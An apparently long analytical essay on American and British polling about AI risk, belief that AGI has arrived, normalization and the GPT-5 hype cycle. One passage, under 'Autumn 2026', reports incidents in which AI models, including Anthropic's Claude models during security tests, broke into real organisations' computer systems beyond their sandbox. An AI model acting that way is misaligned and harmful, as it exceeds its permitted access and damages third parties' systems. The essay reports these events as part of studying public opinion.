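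No comparable survey asks both researchers and the public whether AGI exists. The closest is *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*. In May 2024, it asked 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults how likely it was that some AI could already experience the world from its own point of view, for instance by seeing or by feeling pain.

| Question | AI researchers | US public |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that such an AI exists now (median) | 1% | 5% |
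| Chance that such an AI exists now (mean) | 12% | 16% |
| Chance that it will exist by 2034 (median) | 25% | 30% |
| Chance that it will exist by 2100 (median) | 70% | 60% |
| Chance that it will never exist (median) | 10% | 25% |
| It would be more dangerous to humanity than other AI | 46% agree | 59% agree |

The typical researcher and the typical member of the public both thought it very unlikely that such an AI existed. The means were much higher than the medians because a minority in each group gave high probabilities. The two groups' longer-term forecasts didn't differ significantly, although the public was more inclined to think that such an AI would never arrive.

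The public and researchers differed more on whether certain abilities require subjective experience. Most of the public thought that an AI would need it to perform at a human level as a therapist, a judge or an author of complex books. No more than half of researchers thought this about any ability on the list. So most of the public, unlike most researchers, would have a reason to conclude that a chatbot that gives good therapy feels something. Since 59% of the public also thought that an AI with experiences would be more dangerous, impressive abilities could alarm the public, but rarely researchers, by suggesting that the AI has experiences.

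That seems to conflict with the AIMS finding that people who attribute more of a mind to language models fear AI less. But the danger question was about a hypothetical AI, while the AIMS questions were about chatbots that many people already knew and liked. The people who think a machine with feelings would be dangerous may also be the ones who don't believe they have encountered one.

The public was also more cautious about policy. Two-thirds (66%) wanted governments to regulate such systems immediately, compared with 41% of researchers, and 41% thought developers should never choose to build them, compared with 17% of researchers. The survey doesn't show how much of this caution came from fear for humanity and how much from concern for the AIs.

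Only 6.2% of the invited researchers took part, an even lower rate than Field's. But the invitation said only that the survey was about AI and offered $50, so people with strong views on machine consciousness had no special reason to sign up, which makes the low response rate less of a problem. All the participants had published at leading conferences or in a leading journal in 2022, however, and researchers who build the most advanced systems might answer differently.

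### What people in the industry did in 2026

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems improve AI.

Signing was a stronger act than ticking a box, since it meant asking the government to help slow down one's own industry. But we can't use the letter to estimate what share of the industry is worried, because it records only the people who agreed and signed. If 20,000 employees could have signed, 1,100 would be 5.5% of them, and the rest would include people who disagreed, people who were afraid to sign and people who never saw it. The signatories also didn't have to take a view on whether AGI had arrived. Someone who thinks today's models are nowhere near human level could still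 want a way to slow down the development that might take them past it.

Earlier in 2026, Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster known for long interviews with AI researchers, would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), he wrote that he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason was how quickly AI had advanced in mathematics.

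People seldom announce that they haven't changed their minds, so public conversions make opinion look as if it is moving faster than it is. Others in the field still expect a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate Patel published two weeks later, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that AI would improve itself explosively and surpass every human expert before 2029. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040.

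Patel's reasoning also suggests why the effect of believing that AGI has arrived is hard to measure. A run of mathematical breakthroughs could persuade someone both that AGI is already here and that superintelligence will follow within a few years. If that person then became more worried, a pollster who had asked only about AGI would attribute the increase to the belief that it had arrived, when the forecast of superintelligence might be the whole cause. To separate the two effects, the pollster would have to ask what people expect next, and compare believers and non-believers who expect the same thing.

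## How worry changed as AI became part of ordinary life

The share of Americans who use ChatGPT more than doubled between 2023 and 2026. If familiarity calms people, worry about AI should have fallen over the same years. For a while, fewer people feared extinction and fewer thought AI did more harm than good, but both shares then rose most of the way back. In autumn 2026, most Americans told pollsters that AI might endanger humanity.

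Everyday worries about jobs, privacy, schools or AI's general effect on life can change without any change in people's fear of catastrophe. Pollsters also word their questions so differently that a trend is reliable only if the same organisation has repeated the same question.

### How a technology becomes ordinary

Normalization is the process by which a new technology comes to seem ordinary through use and repetition. The simplest way it could calm people is through harmless experience. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that a chatbot gives seriously harmful advice once in 100 uses or once in 1,000. The chance of 300 harmless uses in a row is about 5% in the first case and 74% in the second. After 300 harmless uses, that person should be about 94% sure that the chatbot has the lower rate.

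Those 300 uses are almost no evidence about the risk of extinction. Most people who warn of a catastrophe are thinking of future systems, so they expect today's chatbot to plan a week of meals without incident, just as people who think the danger is imaginary do. An uneventful year of use therefore gives little reason to favour either view, and familiarity should logically reduce worry about everyday harms much more than worry about catastrophe. In practice, people may let the same feeling influence both worries, as the affect heuristic predicts.

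Normalization could also work through a shifting baseline, because people judge new things against what they are used to. Someone who was amazed in 2022 that a machine could write a poem may take it for granted in 2026. The Quinnipiac University Poll of March 2026 offers tentative evidence of this. The share of Americans who had used AI to research a topic rose from 37% to 51% in a year, but the share who said AI affected their daily lives "a lot" or "some" went from 53% to 50%. More people were using AI, but no more of them felt that it affected their lives. Still, 51% said AI was developing faster than they had expected, so many people's expectations had not kept up with it.

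Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) found that the share of people who thought AI was worse than humans at driving fell by seven points between 2023 and 2026. The share fell by six points for giving financial advice and five for medical advice. Nearly all of this movement was towards "about as well as people", while the share who thought AI was better hardly changed. So the public did notice some progress, but was much more willing to call AI equal to people than superior.

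The "AI effect" is the tendency to stop counting a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. Chess was the standard example of a task that needed real thought until IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Afterwards, many people described its play as fast calculation rather than thought. If people treat every new ability this way, they may never conclude that AGI has arrived.

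This would help explain why the share of Americans who say AI is already more intelligent than people stayed near one in ten while the technology improved. But people who had simply not kept up with AI would give the same answers. To distinguish between these explanations, a pollster would have to ask whether a task that AI has mastered still requires intelligence, and none of these pollsters did. The AI effect also would not necessarily make people calmer, because someone can refuse to call a system intelligent and still fear what it can break into.

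### Worry jumped before most people had used ChatGPT

Two American surveys that began before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 both recorded a sharp rise in worry soon afterward. In AIMS, Anthis and colleagues report, agreement that AI may be harmful to "me personally" rose from 50.7% in 2021 to 58.7% in 2023. Agreement that it may harm people in the United States rose from 64.5% to 70.4%, and that it may harm future generations from 69.2% to 74.7%. "Harmful" could mean anything from a scam to a catastrophe, so these answers measure a general sense of threat.

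Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports the share of people who feel more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. That share rose from 37% in 2021 to 38% in 2022 and 52% in 2023.

Experience with ChatGPT can't explain all of that jump. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that only 18% of adults had used it in 2023. If 38% of those users were already more concerned than excited, like the public as a whole a year earlier, and all the others then became so, the total would have risen by about 11 points, but it rose by 14. Many people must have become concerned in some other way, and there was plenty of worrying news. In March 2023, for example, leading academics and executives signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause on advanced AI development.

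AIMS respondents also came to see slightly more of a mind in AI over this period. Their average rating of its ability to think analytically rose by 4.4 points out of 100, and their rating of its capacity for feelings rose by 2.8. In the 2023 supplement, people who saw more of a mind in language models felt less threatened, but we can't assume from this that the public will become calmer as it sees more of a mind in AI. News about AI could make everyone slightly more impressed and slightly more uneasy, even if the most impressed people remained calmer than others.

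Worry about everyday uses of AI rose in Britain too. NatCen's *How does the public feel about Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* reports that between 2022/23 and 2024/25, concern increased about five of the six uses of AI that both surveys covered. The largest increase, from 44% to 59%, was for assessing who qualifies for welfare, a use that only 18% of adults had heard of. Concern did not increase about driverless cars, which 93% of adults knew about. Familiarity doesn't easily explain this exception, because 90% also knew about facial recognition in policing, and concern about that rose.

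### Worry fell and then returned

The table below follows each question over time. Blank cells mean that there is no comparable national figure.

| US adults | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use ChatGPT (Pew) | | | 18% | 23% | 34% | 44% |
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life (Pew) | 37% | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |
| AI does more harm than good (Gallup) | | | 40% | | 31% | 39% |
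| AI will do more harm than good in day-to-day life (Quinnipiac) | | | | | 44% | 55% in March, 53% in September |
| Workers concerned about losing their job, hours or pay to AI (YouGov) | | | 35% | 34–35% | 35% | 36% |
| Concerned that AI will end the human race (YouGov) | | | 46% in April, 43% in November | 36–39% | 37% in March, 43% in June | |

The last row gives the best support for the idea that familiarity makes people less worried about catastrophe. In April 2023, YouGov found that 46% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race, and 43% that November. By the end of 2024 the figure had fallen to 36%, according to Nanji. More and more people were trying ChatGPT over the same period. YouGov drew its 2023 samples differently, which may explain part of the fall, but a ten-point drop is too large to be due to chance.

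Then the trend reversed. YouGov (2025) found that concern about extinction rose from 37% to 43% between March and June 2025, though people hadn't become less familiar with AI in those three months. A six-point change between two polls of about 1,100 people is only just larger than chance would easily produce. But everyday worry rose too, with the share who expected AI to be bad for society going from 34% in December 2024 to 40% in March 2025 and 47% in June.

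The share of Americans who told Gallup that AI does more harm than good followed a similar path, falling from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025 before returning to 39% in 2026. Semafor linked the rise to AI's spread into businesses and classrooms. By then, 70% of Americans called themselves at least somewhat knowledgeable about AI, up from 64% in 2024.

Quinnipiac's polls provide the clearest case of AI use and worry rising together. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share who said they had never used AI tools fell from 33% to 27%, while the share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% to 55%. The trend tables from Quinnipiac University (2026) suggest that many of the new pessimists had been undecided, because the share with no opinion fell by seven points while the share who expected more good than harm fell by only four.

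Much of this change may have taken place within a few months in early 2025. In spring 2026, 46% of respondents told YouGov that AI's effect on society would be negative, almost the same share as the previous June. If the change was that quick, those months matter more in explaining it than the longer period in which people got used to AI, though the polls don't show why people became more worried then.

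Pew's overall figures look flat after 2023 because they average opposite changes in different age groups. Among adults under 30, the share who were more concerned than excited rose from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026. Among people aged 50 to 64, it fell from 59% to 47%. Younger people also use AI more, with 57% of adults under 50 using ChatGPT, compared with 28% of older adults. So the heavier users became more worried while some of the lighter users became less worried, which is the reverse of what the familiarity theory predicts.

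Some similar polls don't belong in these series. In March 2026, YouGov found that 41% of Americans were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. "A technology" could include nuclear weapons or engineered viruses, so this result can't fill the 2026 gap in the AI series. Even the same question can get different results in different surveys. When AIMS used YouGov's extinction question in 2023, 51.5% said they were concerned, compared with 46% for YouGov.

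### Autumn 2026

In the weeks before the autumn polls, several AI companies admitted that their models had got into other organisations' computers. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. Anthropic explained in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) that testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests. In mid-September, news broke that OpenAI's agents had looked for weaknesses in Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, two months before a major hack.

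Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman and Elon Musk called for slower development of advanced AI. President Trump dismissed the warnings about humanity's survival. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, so people who followed the news heard about a powerful new model, break-ins by AI and warnings from the people who build it at about the same time.

Public First polled 2,064 adults for Politico on 13–15 September. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% of them thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. In total, 63% saw at least a moderate risk.

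On 18 September, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. On 30 September, the Quinnipiac University Poll found that 73% were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, with 38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned.

Comparing that 73% with YouGov's 43% from June 2025 doesn't show that fear of extinction rose, because Quinnipiac's question was easier to agree with. Quinnipiac asked whether future systems "could potentially" threaten survival, while YouGov asks about AI causing "the end of the human race on Earth". In Quinnipiac's March poll, 80% were concerned about AI, but that question was about AI in general and didn't mention survival. Without an earlier answer to the September question, we can't tell how much of the worry was new.

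The "almost certain" figure also needs to be read with caution. In The Argument's poll a few months earlier, only 6% of voters named AI as one of their two top issues. If 17% of adults literally expected AI to destroy humanity, more people would presumably have named it. Events between the two polls may have raised the 17% figure, but some respondents were probably using "almost certain" to express how strongly they disliked AI.

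By September 2026, concern that AI could end humanity had risen among liberals but not among conservatives. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 61% of liberals were concerned, up from 42% in 2023, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. Later that month, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found a similar divide, with 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans calling the risks of AI very serious.

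Everyday worry barely changed in comparison. In September, 53% told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, down from 55% in March. The break-ins and warnings may have made more people fear a catastrophe, but they didn't make more people expect AI to harm their everyday lives.

Opinion about the pace of development was also much the same before and after the summer's incidents, with a large majority saying AI was moving too fast. In an October poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation, 64% said this, while 27% thought the speed was about right and 8% thought it too slow (Fortune, *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast*, 2026). Pew had found 63% saying "too quickly" in February, and YouGov (2026) had found 71% saying "too fast" in May. The questions differed, so the lower October figure doesn't show that people had become more relaxed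 since May.

Support for stopping AI development altogether depended on which other options a poll offered. When Politico asked people to choose between pausing development because AI is already "good enough" and continuing it for the sake of its benefits, 48% chose a pause and 31% chose to continue. Quinnipiac offered four options, and 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News also found that Americans wanted to slow development without stopping it. Some people who chose Politico's pause might therefore have preferred a slowdown if the poll had offered one.

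### More use, incidents, warnings or jobs

People who use AI are generally less worried about its everyday effects. In March, YouGov (2026) found that 47% of Americans expected AI's effects on society to be entirely or mostly negative. The figure was 62% among people who had seen others use AI but had never used it themselves. But users were more worried about extinction in an earlier YouGov survey, where 63% of people who used AI somewhat or very often were concerned that it would end humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used it.

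This contrast fits the example of the 300 harmless uses. Regular users have good evidence that chatbots are useful and rarely harm them, but no such evidence about the risk of extinction. They may also read more about that risk than other people do. But when Haslberger and colleagues randomly encouraged people to use ChatGPT in 2023, fewer of them saw AI as a serious threat to humanity. Perhaps use calms people at first, and the frequent users in YouGov's survey had been more worried to begin with.

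How much people use AI doesn't explain why liberals became more worried and conservatives didn't. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), at the University of Pennsylvania, found in June and July 2026 that Democrats and Republicans used AI about equally. In the previous month, 16% of Democrats and 17% of Republicans had used it almost every day, while 20% of Democrats and 19% of Republicans hadn't used it at all. If using AI affected everyone the same way, worry should have moved in the same direction in both groups.

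Warnings from public figures are a better explanation for the political divide, because liberals and conservatives tend to listen to different people. Trump told the country that the existential risk was exaggerated, and conservatives may have believed him. But liberals may also have grown more afraid because their political opponents now run the government and they trust it less to contain the danger. Pew found that the share of Democrats with little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI rose from 54% in 2024 to 74% in 2026, while among Republicans it fell from 70% to 61%.

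About half of the respondents to the Politico poll thought AI leaders who say the technology could kill humanity really believe it, while 26% saw the warnings as marketing. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported growing concern in September after a week of warnings. The warnings may have frightened people, but there was other alarming news at the time.

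The effect of the break-ins is even harder to isolate. In a June conversation published by The Argument, its political staff had discussed how quickly opinion can move when a theoretical danger becomes real. One of them, Kobe Yank-Jacobs, worried that only a crisis would make AI a major issue. The summer's incidents were real but caused no mass harm, so they were a weak test of that prediction.

Even after the incidents, Quinnipiac found that 52% of Americans were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about AI agents doing so by themselves. That suggests the break-ins weren't the main source of worry, although the 33% could have been lower before they happened. The split also matters for belief in arrival, because someone who mainly fears what criminals and dictators could do with AI needs to believe that it is powerful but not that it is intelligent.

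Fear that AI will take jobs has risen, but mostly about jobs across the country rather than people's own. Pew found that 71% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. The share of workers who feared for their own jobs stayed at about 35% in YouGov's polls from 2023 to 2026, though Quinnipiac, which asked whether AI might make people's jobs obsolete, found an increase from 21% to 30% between 2025 and 2026.

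Concern about jobs probably explains much of the growing everyday worry about AI among young people. The share of under-30s who told Gallup that AI would reduce the number of jobs rose from 62% to 75% in one year, a larger increase than among the public as a whole. The share who thought AI does more harm than good rose from 36% to 47%, the largest increase of any age group.

Job fears did not drive the return of extinction fears in 2025. The share of workers who told YouGov that AI would reduce the number of jobs in their own industry fell from 48% in August 2024 to 31% in June 2025, yet concern about extinction rose by six points in the last three months of that period.

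### Whether any one person grew calmer

National figures can't show whether using AI made people less worried about it. Suppose 500 of 1,000 people are worried about AI. Over three years, 300 of the 1,000 start using a chatbot, and 60 of these new users stop worrying. Meanwhile, 60 of the other 700 start worrying because of alarming news. A pollster would still find 500 worried people and report no change, even though worry among the new users had fallen by 20 percentage points.

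Comparing an age group across years is also difficult because its members change. Anyone aged 18 to 22 in 2026 was too young to take part in Pew's 2021 survey, and people who were 25 or older in 2021 have left the under-30 group. So part of the rise in concern among young adults may come from new people joining the group, and some of those who were in it in 2021 may have become less worried.

A pollster has to question the same people again to find out whether individuals changed their minds. AIMS surveyed different people in each wave, so it can't show whether they did. Pew draws its respondents from a standing panel and may be able to match some people's answers across years, but its published trends compare whole samples.

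Annenberg surveyed the same 1,241 adults in February and March 2026 and again in June and July. Both times, it asked whether AI's impact on the country over the next ten years would be positive or negative. The share expecting a negative impact fell by 1.4 points, well within the range of chance. The survey could detect a real change, since opposition to new data centres nearby rose by 12.5 points among the same people.

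The average stayed steady, but some people must have become more hopeful about AI's impact and others gloomier, because the correlation between people's two answers was only 0.64. Part of that movement is the noise that appears whenever people answer the same question twice.

Annenberg's results by level of use don't establish that regular use calms people. Among heavy users, the share expecting a negative impact fell from 34% in the spring to 29% in the summer, while among non-users it rose from 46% to 54%. But Annenberg regrouped people each time by how much they had used AI in the past month, and more of them were non-users in the summer. If some wary people had stopped using AI and moved into the non-user group, heavy users would look calmer and non-users more worried even if nobody had changed their mind. The groups are also small enough that both changes could be chance.

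Annenberg surveyed the same people twice, so it could compare those who started using AI between the two surveys with those who never did. That would be a fairer test of whether familiarity calms people, but only for everyday worry, because neither survey included a question about catastrophe. The second survey ended on 19 July, eleven days before Anthropic disclosed the first of its break-ins.

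## How hype and disappointment change what people believe about risk

People get used to a technology over years, but a bold promise or a poor launch can change their expectations in a week. The clearest recent example is OpenAI's release of GPT-5 in August 2025, which disappointed many commentators. Officials in the Trump administration took this as evidence that warnings about AGI had been wrong, but polls show no sign that the public became less afraid.

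### The hype cycle

The hype cycle is the idea that expectations of a new technology surge, collapse and then partly recover as people learn what it is good for. The research firm Gartner has drawn it as a curve since 1995, with a "peak of inflated expectations" followed by a "trough of disillusionment". The curve shows expectations rather than performance, so AI could improve steadily through both the peak and the trough.

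AI funding dried up in the 1970s and again around the end of the 1980s, after researchers had promised far more than they delivered, and it recovered both times. But there is only weak evidence that technologies in general follow Gartner's cycle of hype, disappointment and recovery. Gartner's analysts use their own judgment to place each technology on the curve, which makes it hard to test. Some technologies don't follow it. 3D television disappointed people and never recovered, and smartphones spread without a long slump. Anyone who picks the peak afterwards can also fit the curve to almost any technology that has had good and bad years.

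American opinion about AI hasn't clearly followed the hype cycle so far. In YouGov's polls, the share who expect AI to overtake people has fallen since 2023, with no obvious peak or recovery.

### How hype could change fear

Inflated claims about AI could make people more afraid. Someone who believes a chatbot can answer questions as well as an expert in every field may also believe it could help a terrorist build a weapon. If the chatbot then turns out to be worse than promised, that fear should fade.

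A disappointing release could also discredit people who warned that dangerous AI was close, but only partly. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that AI is advancing fast and that it has hit a plateau. Suppose also that a disappointing release has a 90% chance of happening on a plateau and a 50% chance during fast progress, when companies still release cheap models and botch launches. After one such release, this person should lower their estimate of the chance of fast progress from 50% to about 36%. That is a reason to worry somewhat less about the next few years, but not to stop worrying.

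When a warning comes from a company that sells AI, people may dismiss it as advertising. Repeated claims that AGI is here or nearly here could also make the term mean less to people. In August 2025, Lisa Su, the chief executive of the chipmaker AMD, said she believed in AGI but not in "the idea that AI will be smarter than people". If AGI doesn't have to be smarter than people, news of its arrival is much less alarming. No published content analysis appears to have tracked how news reports use the term, so we can't tell how much its meaning has weakened.

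### What OpenAI promised, and what it released

Shortly before the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that testing GPT-5 had scared him. He compared its development to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-5 actually scares him*. TechRadar's *OpenAI's CEO says he's scared of GPT-5* judged his breathless tone more likely to make listeners sceptical than alarmed.

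At the GPT-5 launch on 7 August, Altman called the model "a legitimate PhD-level expert in anything" and a "significant step along our path to AGI" (Gulf News, *OpenAI's GPT-5 is here*). Carissa Véliz of the Institute for Ethics in AI told the BBC that the launch might matter less than the marketing suggested (*OpenAI claims GPT-5 model boosts ChatGPT to 'PhD level'*).

The launch of GPT-5 then went badly. *GPT-5's botched launch has serious consequences*, an issue of the weekly AI newsletter Transformer, lists a broken system for choosing which version of the model answered each question, tight usage limits and an unpopular change of personality. Altman admitted that OpenAI had "totally screwed up some things". The name also raised expectations, because people had learned to expect a much bigger and better model each time the number went up, but GPT-5 was a refinement of earlier models and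 not significantly bigger. A commentary from the University of Edinburgh raised the question of whether AI had just plateaued.

Whether GPT-5 was a disappointment depends on what one compares it with. AI Safety Newsletter's *OpenAI Releases GPT-5* agreed that it was no great leap over rival models or OpenAI's own recent ones, but found large gains over GPT-4, from 2023. GPT-4 could take in about 8,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time. GPT-5 could take in 256,000, which is 32 times as many and about the length of two or three novels. Frequent releases can make fast progress feel slow. If a company reached the same increase by doubling the limit in each of five releases, each one might look like a modest upgrade.

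The evaluation group METR estimates the length of the tasks an AI can complete, measured by how long they would take a person. That length had been growing exponentially, and the publication Transformer pointed out that GPT-5 was on that trend. But METR had also found that AI-written code often passed automatic tests and still needed more work before it could be used. So some of the disappointed users may have noticed a real gap between test scores and usefulness.

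### How officials used the disappointment

Two days after the launch, David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote on X that "Doomer narratives were wrong", as reported in Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025). His full statement, which the economist Tyler Cowen reposted in Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025), is about one particular prediction, that the leading AI would improve itself, leave its rivals behind and quickly become a superintelligence.

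Sacks argued that the opposite was happening. He said the leading models had similar test scores and were developing different strengths, and that companies kept overtaking each other. He also said AI couldn't set its own goals and needed people to prompt it and check its work, so predictions of mass job loss were "as overhyped as AGI itself". Another White House adviser, Sriram Krishnan, went further and called the idea that AGI was imminent "a distraction and harmful and now effectively proven wrong".

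Sacks had good evidence that no AI had taken off on its own by August 2025. But we can infer little from that about what will happen once AI can do most of the work of AI research, which GPT-5 could not. Many warnings also don't depend on one company pulling ahead. Five companies with equally good models could each sell one that helps criminals, and competition might push them to release their models sooner. Sacks himself wrote that the race was "highly dynamic so this could change". Cowen, who liked GPT-5, thought it counted against predictions of both utopia and destruction.

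Transformer warned that the let-down could give people like Sacks "a false sense of security" and make preparing for transformative AI seem less urgent. Sacks kept up the argument. In January, Fortune (2026) reported that he equated calls for stronger safety measures with giving up the race for AI dominance. But he and the administration already favoured light regulation before GPT-5, so the launch may have given them a new argument without changing their minds.

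Later progress disproved the idea of a plateau. About thirteen months after the GPT-5 launch, OpenAI had GPT-6 Astra and an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. Sacks's point about competition has held up better, since several companies still had leading models in 2026. But competition didn't keep those models under control, as the summer's break-ins showed. Anthropic's models broke into real systems while pursuing tasks that testers had given them, so an AI can be dangerous without setting its own goals.

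### Whether the public became less worried

YouGov asked Americans about AI's effects on society six weeks before the launch, in the four days after it, and twice in the following months. The figures come from YouGov (2025), a second poll that August, *Acceptability of AI Uses* (2026) and *AI* (2026). Blank cells mean YouGov published no figure.

| Dates of poll | AI's effects on society will be negative | AI's effects on society will be positive | Concerned that AI will end the human race |
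|---|---|---|---|
| 27–30 June 2025 | 47% | 26% | 43% |
| 8–11 August 2025 | 45% | 32% | |
| 8–10 January 2026 | 49% | 26% | |
| 31 March–2 April 2026 | 46% | 31% | 45% |

The share expecting negative effects hardly changed. Optimism rose six points just after the launch, slightly more than chance would easily explain, but the gain had disappeared by January. The share expecting "very negative" effects rose from 20% in August to 27% in January. It should have fallen if the disappointment had reassured people.

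Concern about extinction was two points higher the next spring than before the launch. Allowing for chance in both polls, the true change could be anything from a fall of about 3.5 points to a rise of about 7.5, so a large lasting fall is unlikely. But the two polls were nine months apart, so fear could have dipped in August and recovered by the spring, or other news could have hidden a calming effect. The August poll was also taken so early that many people had probably heard about the launch but not yet about the disappointment. Pew Research Center (2026) found that the share of people who were more concerned than excited about AI also barely changed between June 2025 and June 2026.

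The public seems to have lowered its expectations of future AI. In August 2025 and spring 2026, YouGov asked how AI compares with professionals now and how it will compare in ten years. The table gives the share who thought AI would be at least as good as the professionals.

| Task | Today, asked in August 2025 | Today, asked in spring 2026 | In ten years, asked in August 2025 | In ten years, asked in spring 2026 |
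|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translating languages | 65% | 67% | 76% | 64% |
| Creating software | 53% | 54% | 64% | 55% |
| Scientific research | 44% | 43% | 56% | 47% |
| Diagnosing medical conditions | 41% | 43% | 55% | 49% |
| Driving cars | 31% | 30% | 46% | 42% |
| Conducting therapy | 25% | 24% | 35% | 28% |

People's opinion of today's AI stayed about the same, but their expectations for AI in ten years fell. YouGov asked about 22 tasks, and the ten-year figure fell for every one except writing legislation, where it did not change. The average fall was about seven points.

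Some of this change may come from how YouGov asked the questions. The published results list the question about the future first in August and the question about today first in the spring. If YouGov asked them in that order, people in the spring had just rated today's AI and may have stayed close to those ratings when they rated future AI. The spring respondents also rated only 15 tasks each, and more of them answered "not sure". Still, the change fits the separate decline in the share who think AI will become more intelligent than people.

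If these expectations really fell, people came to expect less of AI without becoming less afraid that it would end humanity. That is evidence against the simple view that people fear AI because they think it will soon be very powerful, but it isn't conclusive, because YouGov didn't report whether the people who lowered their expectations were the ones who had been afraid.

One explanation is that most of what people fear doesn't depend on AGI. A chatbot can make students lazy, for example, whether or not it is as good as a PhD-level expert. In the Pew report *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*, Kennedy, Yam and colleagues (2025) asked people who rated AI's risks as high to explain why. The most common reason, given by 27%, was that AI would weaken human skills and relationships. Another 18% mentioned false or unreliable information, and 17% mentioned difficulty controlling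 AI.

Fear of AI also existed long before GPT-5. Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, told the interviewer Rob Wiblin that a notable share of the written answers mentioned *The Terminator* or *2001: A Space Odyssey*. People whose fear comes from a film have little reason to drop it because they dislike a chatbot's new personality.

### Whether people think AI is exaggerated

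Most Americans don't seem to think AI is overhyped. In June 2025, Kennedy and colleagues asked 5,023 adults to judge how AI had been described in everything they had heard or read. Only 21% said it had been made "a bigger deal than it really is", while 36% said it had been made a smaller deal and 36% said the descriptions were about right. Another 5% had heard nothing about AI. Yam had expected more people to call it exaggerated because she felt saturated with AI headlines.

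Republicans and Democrats were equally likely to call AI exaggerated, at 21% each. Men were more likely to call it exaggerated than women (26% and 17%), and adults under 30 more likely than those aged 65 and over (26% and 17%). Men and young adults were also less likely to be more concerned than excited about AI, which fits the idea that people who see hype worry less. But Black Americans were ten points more likely than white Americans to call AI exaggerated, and the two groups were about equally concerned.

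Pew's question doesn't distinguish between exaggerated benefits and exaggerated dangers. Someone who says people make too small a deal of AI may be excited about new medicines or afraid that nobody is taking the risk of extinction seriously. Pew also asked the question two months before GPT-5 came out, so the answers can't show whether the launch made more people think AI was overhyped.

By February 2026, 54% of Americans thought companies were investing too much in AI, 22% thought the amount was about right and 4% thought it was too little (YouGov, 2026). This doesn't contradict Pew's result, because someone could think companies are spending too much either because they will never earn the money back or because AI will work so well that it destroys jobs. In the same poll, 63% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, and 45% expected it to have a mostly negative effect on the economy, compared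 with 16% who expected a mostly positive one.

People can also be tired of hearing about AI without thinking it is harmless. Talker Research (2026), a commercial survey firm, found that 54% of US adults were getting tired of hearing about AI, and 46% said it was everywhere and nearly impossible to escape.

### Whether warnings are a kind of advertising

Some critics think that talk of danger is a form of hype. A product that might end the world must be extremely powerful, so a company's warning about its own product can also impress customers and investors. It can also draw attention away from more ordinary faults, such as chatbots making things up. Critics can point to Altman, who compared GPT-5 to the Manhattan Project just before he released it. The release was a modest upgrade with a broken feature.

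But many of the people who warn about AI have no AI to sell. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make modern AI possible, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks. Nate Soares, who gave the talk at Harvard, runs a non-profit institute that wants companies to stop building superintelligence. They may still gain attention, donations or book sales from their warnings, but not customers for a chatbot. The 1,100 employees who asked the US government for ways to slow AI development were inviting limits on their own industry.

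Not all AI companies act as though alarm is good for business. Nvidia's Jensen Huang complained in early 2026 that critics of AI were winning "the battle of narratives", which he called "extremely hurtful" (The Star, 2026). Companies can also profit from reassurance, because a calm public is less likely to demand limits on what they sell. So if a commercial motive is a reason to distrust warnings, it is also a reason to distrust claims that AI is safe.

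A warning can be true even if the person giving it benefits from it. A firm that sells smoke alarms profits from fear of fire, but fire is still a real danger. The critics' argument is a good reason to give little weight to an executive's feelings about an unreleased product, but a much weaker reason to dismiss evidence that outsiders can check, such as a test in which a model breaks into a computer network.

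Politico's poll found that the public is divided about motives, but many people who distrust the leaders of AI companies still worry. In Quinnipiac's September 2026 poll, 74% of Americans distrusted those leaders and 73% were concerned about human survival. Those figures add up to 147%, so at least 47% of Americans held both views.

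## Whether belief and worry turn into support for regulation

Americans who see more danger in AI are much more likely to want the government to slow it down or ban parts of it. But most people who aren't especially frightened also want safety rules, so believing that advanced AI has arrived can't add many people to the majority who support them. The belief could have a larger effect on which rules people want and how much they care whether politicians pass any.

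### Risk, trust and restrictions

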